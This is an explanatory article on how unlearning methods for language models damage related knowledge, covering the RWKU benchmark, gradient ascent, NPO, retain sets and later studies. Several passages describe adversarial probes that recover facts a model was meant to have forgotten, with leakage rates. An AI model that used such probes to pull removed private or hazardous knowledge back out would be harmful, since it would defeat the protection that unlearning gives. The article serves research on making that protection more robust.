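# Collateral damage to neighboring knowledge when language models unlearn facts

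## How a model is made to forget a fact, and what counts as a neighboring fact

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, without retraining it from scratch. The material may be a person's address, the text of a novel or a laboratory protocol. Unlearning methods make the model worse at producing this material, but they also tend to damage its knowledge of related facts that nobody meant to remove, which researchers call collateral damage.

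*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests unlearning on famous people, includes the novelist Stephen King among its targets. Unlearning should remove the model's knowledge of who wrote "The Shining" but keep its knowledge that Jack Nicholson plays Jack Torrance in the film. King is the unlearning target, and the fact about the actor is neighboring knowledge, which is closely related to the target but should not be forgotten. The forget set contains the texts or questions that carry the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains those that carry knowledge the model should keep. Locality is the degree to which unlearning leaves the neighboring facts intact. Utility covers the model's general abilities afterwards, such as broad knowledge, reasoning and fluent writing.

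The line between target and neighbor is less clear than this example suggests. To find neighbors, Jin and colleagues followed the links on each target's Wikipedia page, then filtered the results by popularity and with the help of GPT-4. One of their sample questions asks for a missing word in the title of the novella behind "The Shawshank Redemption". King wrote the novella, but the question counts as neighboring knowledge because its subject is the film. Another question asks who wrote "Lord of the Flies", an early influence on King. The answer, William Golding, is among the facts to forget, so a method that removed only knowledge about King would fail this question.

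Other researchers define neighboring facts differently. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) sorts the neighbor sets in earlier work into three kinds, using the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi as its example. If the model is to forget that Varchi was born in Florence, facts about Florence are direct neighbors, and facts about other humanists, such as Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch, are indirect neighbors. The third kind is questions with a similar sentence structure, whatever their subject. The kinds of neighbors a benchmark includes will affect how much damage it measures.

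The words around a harmless question can also bring it close to the target. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. A model that had unlearned hazardous biology answered "chlorophyll" to the plain question, but produced a string of nonsense when a preface mentioned biosecurity. The same model scored 56.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. When an example from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, preceded each MMLU question, the score fell to 29.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The distraction of an irrelevant preface may explain part of that fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since a model unlearned with Ling and colleagues' own method still scored 43.0 percent under the same conditions. A good general score is therefore weak evidence of locality, which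 needs a separate test.

### Why developers do not simply retrain

Interest in unlearning for language models began largely with privacy. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the Korean chatbot Iruda, whose makers faced a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out people's home addresses and bank account numbers. European law gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", which is hard to exercise when a model has memorized their data. Copyright holders have a similar complaint about models that reproduce their books. Another motive is safety, because a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous biology might help someone build a weapon. Training a model to refuse such requests leaves the knowledge available to anyone who gets around the refusal. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) also cites user deletion requests and offensive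 cybersecurity as reasons for unlearning.

In principle, the right procedure is to delete the forget set from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as this retrained one would. Collateral damage is then the loss of anything the retrained model would still know. But training a large model is extremely expensive, and Jang and colleagues point out that the developer would have to repeat it for every deletion request. A larger budget also would not solve the problem of finding what to delete, because a model may have picked up one fact about King from many scattered passages. Jin and colleagues compare finding them all to searching for a needle in a haystack. For real-world knowledge, then, nobody has the retrained model to compare with, so experimenters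 usually measure damage against the original model.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to raise p(y|x), the probability that the model assigns to a text y after a prompt x. It does so by minimizing the average of −log p(y|x). Jang and colleagues reversed the sign for texts that the model should forget. Gradient ascent (GA) therefore minimizes

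L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y|x).

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Halving the probability of a text always lowers the loss by 0.69, whether the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a billion to one in two billion. Suppressing a text that the model has already forgotten therefore lowers the loss as much as suppressing one it still knows, and the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show this in a simple classifier, where the gradient on an already forgotten example keeps a roughly constant size, so each step moves the weights away from their original values by about as much as the last.

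The model also uses the weights changed during unlearning to handle every other text. When Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to a language model, forgetting improved briefly, but utility soon dropped to zero and the model began to write gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

Jang's group had reported much less harm. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, gradient ascent did little or no harm on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. The two results are compatible. Jang's group counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than passages it had never seen, which suggests a natural place to stop. They too found substantial harm when they tried to remove many passages at once. Zhang and colleagues agree that early stopping can prevent collapse, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop. Jang's thirteen tests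 measured utility, and none was designed to test facts near the forgotten passages, so they provide very little evidence about locality.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. Let r be the probability of a forget-set text under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. At the start r is 1, and it shrinks as unlearning proceeds. The loss is

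L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Because 1 + r^β can never fall below 1, the loss can never fall below zero.

The gradient shows what has changed. Only the current model's probability depends on the weights, so the gradient of r is r times the gradient of log p(y|x). Differentiating the loss for one text then gives

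gradient of L_NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × gradient of log p(y|x).

The last factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so for each text NPO pushes in the same direction, scaled by a weight. At r = 1 the weight is 2/2 = 1, so the two methods begin identically. If β = 0.1 and the text has become ten billion times less likely, then r = 10^-10 and r^β = 0.1. The weight is then 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, which reduces the push by about four fifths.

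The ratio r compares probabilities for a whole text, and a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads). In a text of 100 tokens, r therefore reaches 10^-10 when the probability of each token falls by an average of only about a fifth. Even then the push continues at 18 percent of its full strength. A larger β weakens the push sooner, while a β close to zero turns NPO back into gradient ascent. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

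This improves stability, but the weight depends only on the forget-set text. Neither formula includes a term for neighboring facts, such as those about Jack Nicholson, so NPO limits how hard the model is pushed without accounting for which other facts the push could damage.

### Other ways to make a model forget

The experiments also include several other methods. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the target with "I do not know the answer" or something similar. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of texts to prefer an invented description of the target over a true one. NPO is DPO without the preferred text.

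Two methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In-context unlearning instructs the model in the prompt to answer as if it had never known about the target. Representation engineering works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Jin and colleagues record these activations under a prompt in which the model is described as knowing the target well and under one in which it is described as not knowing it well, then use the difference to steer the model while it answers.

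Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), also alters activations, but does so by changing the model's weights. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations on forget-set text toward a random direction with a chosen strength, while a second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. An earlier version of the WMDP work instead used a "novice minus expert" direction, much like the one in representation engineering.

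Most of the weight-changing methods can use either full fine-tuning, which may alter every weight in the model, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA therefore restricts the changes that unlearning can make.

Researchers still use these methods. Su and colleagues chose gradient ascent and NPO as two of their three test methods in 2026, and Ling and colleagues compare their own method with gradient ascent and RMU.

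### The retain-set loss, and what it leaves exposed

The usual protection against collateral damage is a second term in the loss. The developer minimizes

L = L_forget + λ L_retain, with L_retain = average over the retain set of −log p(y|x).

The first term suppresses the forget set, the second trains the model as usual on texts it should keep, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In some versions, the second term instead penalizes any departure from the original model's predictions on the retain set. RMU's second term penalizes departures from the original model's activations on that set.

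The retain loss helped when Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came close to the retrained model's behavior on those authors while largely preserving utility. Surprisingly, raising the retain loss's weight λ from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer, leaving NPO to remove the particular facts. At λ = 5 forgetting got worse again, though utility was still rising.

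The retain loss is an average over the texts in the retain set. If those texts are articles about chess and geology, an update that makes the model forget who played Jack Torrance raises the loss only if it also worsens the model's predictions about chess or geology. The loss protects facts outside the set only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as facts inside it. Retain sets are also small. *CURaTE* (2026) lists sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks, and treats even these as a burden because someone has to collect them and check their quality.

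One way to protect neighboring facts is to fill the retain set with them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set are damaged most, and it proposes sampling those more often during training. But text close enough to protect the neighbors may also teach the target back to the model. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets specific to biology and cybersecurity, but used general Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They acknowledged that with such a retain set, the method cannot determine exactly which knowledge is removed and which is kept.

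A method's name does not always indicate whether it uses a retain loss. *CURaTE* lists NPO among the methods that do, but the NPO formula in RWKU has no retain term. Jin and colleagues supply no retain texts for training, so their results for gradient ascent and NPO show how the forget loss alone affects neighboring facts.

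## The RWKU experiment: making models forget famous people

Jin and colleagues modeled RWKU on a realistic removal request, in which a developer has a trained model and a person's name but no list of the training documents about that person. The benchmark provides only the name, usually with a short description to avoid confusion. It includes no forget corpus, because providing private or copyrighted text for unlearning could leak it again, and no retain corpus, because a small sample may not resemble the original training data. Most methods still need text to train on, so Jin's group had the original model describe each person and used those descriptions as the forget set.

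The 200 targets are the people on a YouGov fame ranking whose Wikipedia pages drew the most views. They need to be famous because forgetting can only be tested on facts the model has learned. The researchers checked that three models, Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, predicted Wikipedia passages about these people better than passages about obscure subjects or passages from pages too recent to be in the models' training data.

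GPT-4 then wrote more questions than needed from the Wikipedia pages. The group kept those that Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, could answer, and checked these by hand. This left 13,131 forget probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions designed to elicit the fact. The group produced the 11,379 neighbor probes in the same way, with questions about the filtered Wikipedia links, but used only fill-in-the-blank sentences and direct questions. All these filters favor well-known facts that Llama 3 8B already knew, so RWKU gives little information about what happens to obscure neighbors.

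Each answer's score is its ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "Jack Nicholson" and the model answers "Nicholson", the score is one half, or 50 on the scale used here. Successful unlearning should lower the forget score and leave the neighbor score unchanged.

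### What forgetting cost the neighbors

In the main experiment, the group removed knowledge of one person at a time from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over 100 targets. The table gives the scores for full fine-tuning and for the two methods that don't change the weights. The last column shows how many points the neighbor score fell for each point the forget score fell.

| Method | Forget score | Neighbor score | Forgetting gained | Neighbor points lost | Lost per point gained |
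|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | | | |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 41.9 | 79.0 | 37.7 | 11.7 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 53.4 | 18.1 | 0.34 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 46.5 | 23.3 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 0.94 |
| In-context unlearning | 12.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 35.0 | 0.52 |
| Representation engineering | 34.8 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 1.07 |

NPO made the model forget much more than GA did and damaged neighboring knowledge more, with nearly the same damage per unit of forgetting. DPO reached the same forget score as GA but did three times the damage. Jin and colleagues point out that DPO rewards the model for inventing facts about the target, which encourages it to invent facts in general. After DPO, the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, fell from 53.5 to 25.8, which fits that explanation.

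These ratios come from one stopping point for each method and weight points on different sets of questions equally, so small differences between them mean little. The large gap between DPO and the other two methods seems real, though. On Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model that started from lower scores (51.8 and 58.3), the same calculation gives 0.27 for GA, 0.25 for NPO and 0.72 for DPO.

In-context unlearning lowered the neighbor score by 35 points, even though it only adds an instruction to the prompt and leaves every fact about the neighbors in the model. The model must have applied the instruction too broadly. Something similar probably happened with rejection tuning, where the score on direct questions about neighbors fell from 85.3 to 45.6, while the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about them fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. A low neighbor score can therefore mean that the model has lost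 a fact or that it has become less likely to state it, and in both cases a user who asks doesn't get the answer.

This damage would not have been visible on MMLU, where the score fell only from 65.7 to 64.8 under NPO. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), a later study that also ran RWKU on 100 targets, reports an MMLU sample of 171 questions per target, so the drop amounts to about one and a half questions. Representation engineering also ended at 64.8, although it had cut the neighbor score by more than half. Academic multiple-choice questions have little to do with a celebrity's films or friends, and picking an option is easier than recalling a name. TriviaQA scores reflected more of the damage, falling from 53.5 to 41.2 under NPO and to 17.9 under representation engineering. But GA lowered the TriviaQA score by only one point while lowering the neighbor score by nearly twelve, so TriviaQA can't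 replace questions about the neighbors themselves.

### The choice of training text

Jin's group also ran GA on each target's Wikipedia page instead of descriptions the model had written. The forget scores were nearly the same, 41.4 with Wikipedia and 41.9 with the model's own text, but the neighbor scores were 68.1 and 79.0, respectively. The Wikipedia text therefore did about twice the damage for the same amount of forgetting.

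The RWKU paper suggests that a Wikipedia page covers more of the facts about a person but also contains much irrelevant material, whereas text generated by the model is closer to the knowledge stored in the model. This is plausible because GA suppresses the whole text, including any passages about other people.

In the same experiment, the group measured how badly each model predicted passages about the target and passages about unrelated subjects, with higher scores for worse predictions. On the unrelated passages, the original model scored 230.4. GA on Wikipedia text raised this to 766.2, while GA on the model's own text left it nearly unchanged at 231.0, which supports the explanation. But on passages about the target, GA on the model's own text raised the score only from 226.7 to 258.6, compared with 1,640.9 for GA on Wikipedia text. Someone could probably still find out whether the model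 had once read about this person. Some of the better locality may therefore come from less thorough forgetting, which the question scores do not measure.

In later work, the advantage of self-written text looks less dependable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, questioned a model repeatedly about a target, mapped what it recalled, and turned the map into training questions. They compared these with questions GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia, using Llama 2 7B, LoRA and eight RWKU targets. With GA, the questions from the model's own memory produced more forgetting (14.1 points against 8.2) with the same neighbor loss, about five points, much as in 2024. With NPO, the Wikipedia questions produced about four points each of forgetting and neighbor loss, while the questions from the model's memory produced 34.8 points of forgetting and 28.6 of neighbor loss. In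 that last run, MMLU again hardly changed, falling from 42.4 to 41.2, while TriviaQA fell from 40.6 to 16.6.

*From Anchors to Supervision* also tried to protect neighboring facts by putting them in the retain set. It replaced general Wikipedia text with questions about people and works near the target. Although these questions were written specifically for each target, the neighbor score rose by only 1.9 points with one form of retain loss and 1.3 with another.

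### Smaller updates and larger batches

LoRA did less damage to neighboring knowledge in RWKU mainly because it also made the model forget less of the target knowledge. GA with LoRA finished at 61.3 on the forget probes and 85.3 on the neighbors, and NPO with LoRA at 69.7 and 86.7. GA with LoRA lost 0.30 neighbor points per point of forgetting, almost the same as with full fine-tuning, and NPO with LoRA lost 0.40, which is slightly worse. Excellent locality after LoRA unlearning may therefore mean only that the model forgot very little.

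Restricting the update to part of the network gave a more promising result. Jin and colleagues trained four consecutive layers of Llama 3 at a time and froze the others. Changing the earliest layers gave the best forgetting, and they report no effect on neighboring knowledge. If this holds up, it avoids the trade-off that every other method in the paper faced. They suggest that the early layers may store more of the facts, or that the update may distort the meaning of keywords tied to the target. The second possibility is less encouraging, because a model that only fails to recognize a name might still give the facts when a question avoids the name.

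Removing many people at once, in batches of 10 to 50, was much harder. GA began to collapse at 30 targets. DPO and NPO left both the forget and neighbor scores roughly unchanged, so they avoided damage only because they didn't remove the targeted knowledge. Only rejection tuning stayed stable, and it had little effect on the neighbors. A company with millions of users would receive many removal requests, so the single-target table probably shows these methods at their best.

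### Facts that come back in another form

Rejection tuning has a different weakness. It produces shallow forgetting, in which the model fails a direct question but gives the fact when asked in another way. The score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions about the target, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had learned to decline questions but could still complete sentences containing the same facts. Other methods show a milder version of this problem. After NPO, the scores were 21.0 on direct questions and 33.4 on blanks, and after in-context unlearning they were 1.9 and 26.2.

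The nine types of adversarial probe deliberately test the same weakness. Some add instructions, encouragement, a role or background information around the question. Others change its wording, format or language, or reverse it so that the person's name becomes the answer. After GA, the model scored 46.7 on these probes, compared with 31.6 on direct questions. It resisted the probes better after rejection tuning (22.8) and NPO (24.8).

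Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a similar gap for the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, adversarial prompts recovered the facts in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of attempts after unlearning that changed the model's weights, compared with 87.5 percent without unlearning.

### What the scores leave out

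ROUGE-L compares words, so it can score wrong answers too high and right answers too low. If the reference is "Jack Nicholson", an answer that denies it was Jack Nicholson gets full marks because it contains both words. "America" gets nothing if the reference is "the United States". More importantly, a refusal, a false name and nonsense can all score zero. In the examples Jin's group examined, in-context unlearning and rejection tuning usually made the model refuse, while GA, DPO and NPO tended to make it give a wrong answer. The difference matters for a living person, since an invented biography may do more harm than the real one.

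Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show that models with similar drops in forget score can leak very different amounts of information. They used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 models forget ten RWKU targets under different reward rules, then had a separate AI judge label the answers to held-out questions. In the three-billion-parameter model, a rule that rewarded refusal lowered the forget score by a median of 26.1 points, and a rule that penalized both refusal and a list of forbidden terms lowered it by 21.7. According to the judge, the typical model under the first rule avoided every question and leaked nothing, while under the second it leaked information about the target in 45 percent of its answers. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also treats ROUGE-L as a weaker signal than an AI judge's verdict, and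 keeps the original RWKU scores mainly for comparison with older work.

RWKU relied largely on Wikipedia's links and GPT-4 to separate facts about a target from neighboring knowledge, and some of the resulting distinctions are debatable. A better scoring method would not resolve where to draw that line. For example, a method that removed everything about Stephen King would lose neighbor points on the question about his novella. Some of the measured collateral damage may therefore be forgetting that the person who asked for removal would have wanted, but it is impossible to tell how much from the averages.

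Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this problem central to their case against existing benchmarks in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They argue that a model must forget a few facts under every possible phrasing but keep everything else, which nobody can list. A request to forget the Challenger disaster doesn't specify whether the model should still know when the shuttle first flew. Only the retain set specifies that, so in their words it "defines the effective forget set". They fault RWKU for sampling its neighbors without controlling how close they are to the target, and for using reversed and reworded questions that are not tied to specific facts.

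An alternative, SUITE, covers four topics. For each, it lists 25 facts to forget and includes questions about them that are direct, reversed, or indirect, using clues that omit the topic's name. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of these questions gets the model to state it. The questions the model should still be able to answer fall into 16 tiers of decreasing closeness, with extra sets that share only the wording or the sentence structure of the forget questions.

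To show what coarser data misses, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on a simpler set about the Challenger disaster, with direct questions to forget and related questions to keep. After NPO, the model recalled 16 percent of the facts when asked directly, down from 92 percent, but it revealed 96 percent when every type of question was included. Accuracy on the closest tier, such as other facts about the shuttle, dropped from 44 to 16 percent, while accuracy on general knowledge went from 86 to 85 percent. RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, failed in a way that resembles the keyword explanation for early-layer unlearning. The model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger", even where the word had nothing to do with the disaster. It still revealed 80 percent of the facts when indirect questions were added, up from 4 percent with direct questions alone.

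Training on the finer SUITE data helped considerably. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, average accuracy on the retain questions rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, close to the original model's 51.1, and the share of recoverable facts fell from 16 to 4 percent. Peleg and colleagues say that both forgetting and retention improved for every method except RMU, but in their own figures for NPO, retention fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.8 percent, while recoverable facts fell from 96 to 12 percent.

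The comparison is good evidence that a benchmark needs a finely marked boundary, though it covers only one topic and one small model. It does not show that SUITE's boundary is the right one. Gemini 3 Pro generated the tiers and the researchers corrected them by hand, so a language model and a few people still decided what belongs to the disaster. SUITE's advantage is that it records this decision where others can dispute it. A developer would have to make a similar decision for each removal request.

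### RWKU scores since 2024

The 2024 table is best read as a record of what these methods did to Llama 3 8B, which is now an old model. Most later work with RWKU does not extend the table. *From Anchors to Supervision* averages over eight targets on an older model, and Balbastre and colleagues report medians over ten targets they selected themselves. *Confess What You Know* (2026) and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both use the first ten targets on the list, but the second tests a different kind of model, one that generates text by filling in masked words. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) pools the targets into groups of up to 20 and reports its own retain score.

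The closest match is *What Should LLMs Forget*, which uses the same Llama 3 8B model and the same types of probe. Its original model scores slightly lower, at 76.9 on the forget probes and 87.6 on the neighbor probes. NPO lowers these scores to 31.5 and 72.1, a loss of 0.34 neighbor points per point of forgetting, the same rate as in 2024. GA lowers them to 68.4 and 79.8, losing 7.8 neighbor points for only 8.5 points of forgetting. That is a rate of 0.92, compared with 0.31 for Jin's group. Such a large difference between two runs of the simplest method suggests that training settings can matter as much as the choice of method, which is a reason not to rank methods across papers.

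The comparison within that study is fairer. The better version of the study's own method, which samples vulnerable neighbors more often, reached a forget score of 22.6 and a neighbor score of 71.1, a loss of 0.30 neighbor points per point of forgetting. It forgets more than NPO did, but the neighbor loss per point is nearly the same.

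## Which facts are damaged, and why

RWKU labels each fact as target, neighbor or unrelated, so it gives only a rough idea of how far damage spreads. Su and colleagues measured the spread more directly. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of content and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B unlearn each of the 100 sets separately, using GA, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted words.

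The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After GA on Llama, average perplexity was 5.20 times its original level on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on passages about other topics. Average damage fell in this order for both models and all three methods, but it extended to passages about other topics.

To compare runs that forget by different amounts, Su and colleagues define

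damage ratio = ln(R_other) / ln(R_forget),

where R is the perplexity of a text after unlearning divided by its perplexity before. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p per token, so the ratio compares how much log-probability a typical token lost in each text. A ratio of 0 means that the other text escaped damage, and a ratio of 1 means that it suffered as much as the forget set. The averages above give ln 3.80 / ln 5.20, or about 0.81, for the same topic and ln 2.42 / ln 5.20, or about 0.54, for other topics. These two values are only illustrative, because Su's group computed the ratio for each pair of text sets rather than from overall averages.

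GA was barely selective when measured by perplexity, but it was more selective on a multiple-choice test written from the same passages, where Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Perplexity depends on every word of a passage, including its phrasing, so much of the rise probably reflects worse prediction of Wikipedia prose rather than lost facts. GA also removed little of what it was meant to remove, since the model still answered 52.1 percent of the forget-set questions correctly, down from 61.4. Su and colleagues ran the test only for GA on Llama.

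NPO and UNDIAL seem to do much less collateral damage, but they also caused much less forgetting. They raised forget-set perplexity to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its original level, compared with 12.85 times for GA on Qwen.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

Damage also varied between forget sets under identical settings, so Su's group tried to predict it in advance. They trained three standard regression models to estimate the damage ratio from 80 features of the two texts, such as length, vocabulary and similarity of content, which can all be measured without an unlearning run. On topics left out of training, the best regression model explained 53 to 87 percent of the variation, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. On a tenth topic, set aside entirely, it explained 58 to 89 percent.

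Those figures come from whichever of three regression models did best in each case, and a developer could not know beforehand which one that would be. For GA on Qwen, one model explained 75 percent of the variation on the tenth topic and another only 26 percent. The paper also gives rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between the predicted and actual damage from UNDIAL in one passage, but 0.59 for what appears to be the same test in a control experiment on Llama. The predictor is therefore best used as Su and colleagues recommend, to decide which forget sets to check first.

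The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's content, and passages with similar content have similar embeddings. Greater distance meant less damage. Long documents and forget sets with very similar passages tended to do more damage. Distance alone gave a weaker ranking than the full set of features for GA (0.43 versus 0.54) and NPO (0.35 versus 0.56), so closeness of content explains only part of the damage.

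### Why nearby examples change

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) explain the effect of distance using linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Linear regression represents each example as a vector and predicts by taking its dot product with the model's weights. Gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for a kept example x_q changes in proportion to x_q · x_f, which measures the overlap between the two. If the vectors are perpendicular, the prediction stays the same.

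The expected squared error on the kept example then exceeds that of a retrained model by approximately

(x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²,

where σ² is the noise in the data and c depends on the deleted example, the step size and the number of steps, but not on x_q. The overlap enters as a square because the error does. For vectors of length one, an overlap of 0.9 gives 0.81 and an overlap of 0.1 gives 0.01, so the closer example suffers 81 times as much. More steps increase c for every kept example alike. In this model, stopping early reduces the damage without making it any more selective.

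Dolgova and Stich compare with a retrained model because deleting data should cause some loss. In one experiment they removed half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network retrained without them recognized 47.4 percent of the deleted pictures and 49.6 percent of new couch pictures, so an unlearned network that recognized none of the deleted pictures would have lost too much. A comparison with the original network would count the expected drop in accuracy from having fewer couch pictures as collateral damage. The choice of comparison matters less for Su's results, because 50 passages are a tiny part of Llama's training data on any topic. Retraining without them would hardly have changed its predictions, so nearly all the damage outside the forget set is collateral.

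Training on the retain set does not necessarily repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyze random labeling, which trains a classifier on the deleted examples with random answers, and add ordinary training on every retained example. In the limit of this process, the classifier gives the retained examples the same scores as a retrained model would, but it can still be wrong about a new example close to the deleted ones.

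An unlearned model may score a new example differently from a retrained model, however well it performs on the retain set. This can happen when the example's vector combines a part built from retained examples with a part built from deleted ones. Training on the retain set determines how much the first part adds to the score. The random labels push the second part's contribution to zero because they average out to a coin flip. If the retrained model would give the new example a score of 3, of which 1 comes from the second part, the unlearned model gives it a score of 2.

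The proofs cover only linear models, and the experiments cover only image classifiers, but the experiments did show the predicted pattern. When Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from a set of handwritten digits, the digits that the network represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

The evidence from language models comes from *What Should LLMs Forget*, which found that unlearning does the most damage to the retained examples closest to the forget set. The paper measured distance in the model's internal representations, and damage as the change in ROUGE-L between the model's answers before and after unlearning. The finding matches the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but it does not test the square law. The paper also compares the unlearned model's answers with the original model's rather than a retrained model's.

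### What makes two facts close

The distance between two facts' vectors does not show what the facts must have in common to be close. Chang and Lee (2025) compared three possibilities in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* They made Llama 3 8B unlearn 150 questions about ten famous people, then tested it on questions about people linked to the targets, questions about people in the same professions, and questions with a similar sentence structure. If the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?", these might be questions about Emma Watson, questions about Mark Twain, and "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

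To find questions with similar structures, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another. Their similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer question. Structurally similar questions scored at least 0.75, and questions in the other two groups scored at most 0.4.

After gradient ascent, a combined score for wording, meaning, confidence and correctness fell by 42 percent for linked people, 43 percent for people in the same profession and 51 percent for similar structures. After negative preference optimization, it fell by 43, 43 and 52 percent. The score also fell most for similar structures after direct preference optimization and rejection tuning.

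The paper's text describes the same pattern for the invented authors in TOFU, but the figures in its appendix do not show it. GA lowered performance by 35 percent on the structurally similar questions and by 42 percent on the other authors' questions, while NPO lowered it by about 61 percent on both. Each group had only 34 questions, so the result for real people is the better evidence.

The damage may depend more on the relation between a person and a date than on the sentence pattern. When Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, the structurally similar group still lost more after GA, 56 percent against 49. Questions about Mandela's and Rowling's dates of birth are about the same kind of fact, however they are phrased.

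Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give an example that fits this reading. They computed the weight update that would make Llama 3.2 1B unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". They then compared it with the updates for other facts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.84 for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and about 0.08 for more distant facts, such as what salt or diamond contains.

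The similarity arises from how the updates are computed. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the activations entering that part of the network and the gradients coming back into it. The cosine similarity of two such updates is the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their gradients. Similarities of 0.95 and 0.88, for example, would give 0.84. Both sentences concern the capital of a European country, so the model's representations just before the answer are mostly the same. As Sondej and Yang point out, a model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting what "capital" means.

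The same comparison across languages may help explain why neighboring facts are damaged while the target fact remains recoverable. The English update had a similarity of 54 percent with the update for the same fact in German, but only 16 percent in Russian and 4 percent in Portuguese. Unlearning the English sentence about Paris would thus disturb the English sentence about Madrid much more than the Russian sentence about Paris. However, these figures only compare updates in one small model, and Sondej and Yang did not count how many answers the model lost in this example.

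Context can also bring a question closer to the forgotten material. Ling and colleagues suggest that adding a biosecurity preface to a harmless question activates features near that material, leaving the model in an internal state that its later layers can no longer use. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) also cites findings that unlearning affects facts connected to the target by inference.

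### Training more often on close examples

The remedy in *What Should LLMs Forget*, adaptive neighborhood sampling, ranks the retained examples by distance from the forget set, with the closest first, and gives each a sampling weight

w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / K),

where K is the number of examples in the chosen neighborhood. With β = 3, training uses the closest example almost four times as often as one outside the neighborhood, and an example halfway out 2.5 times as often. The distances barely changed during training, so one calculation at the start was enough.

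On RWKU, adding this step raised the neighbor score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forget score changed by half a point or less in each case. The original model scored 87.6, so the step recovered about a quarter of the loss. With the second algorithm, it only made up for harm done by other parts of the same method, since the baseline had already scored 71.9.

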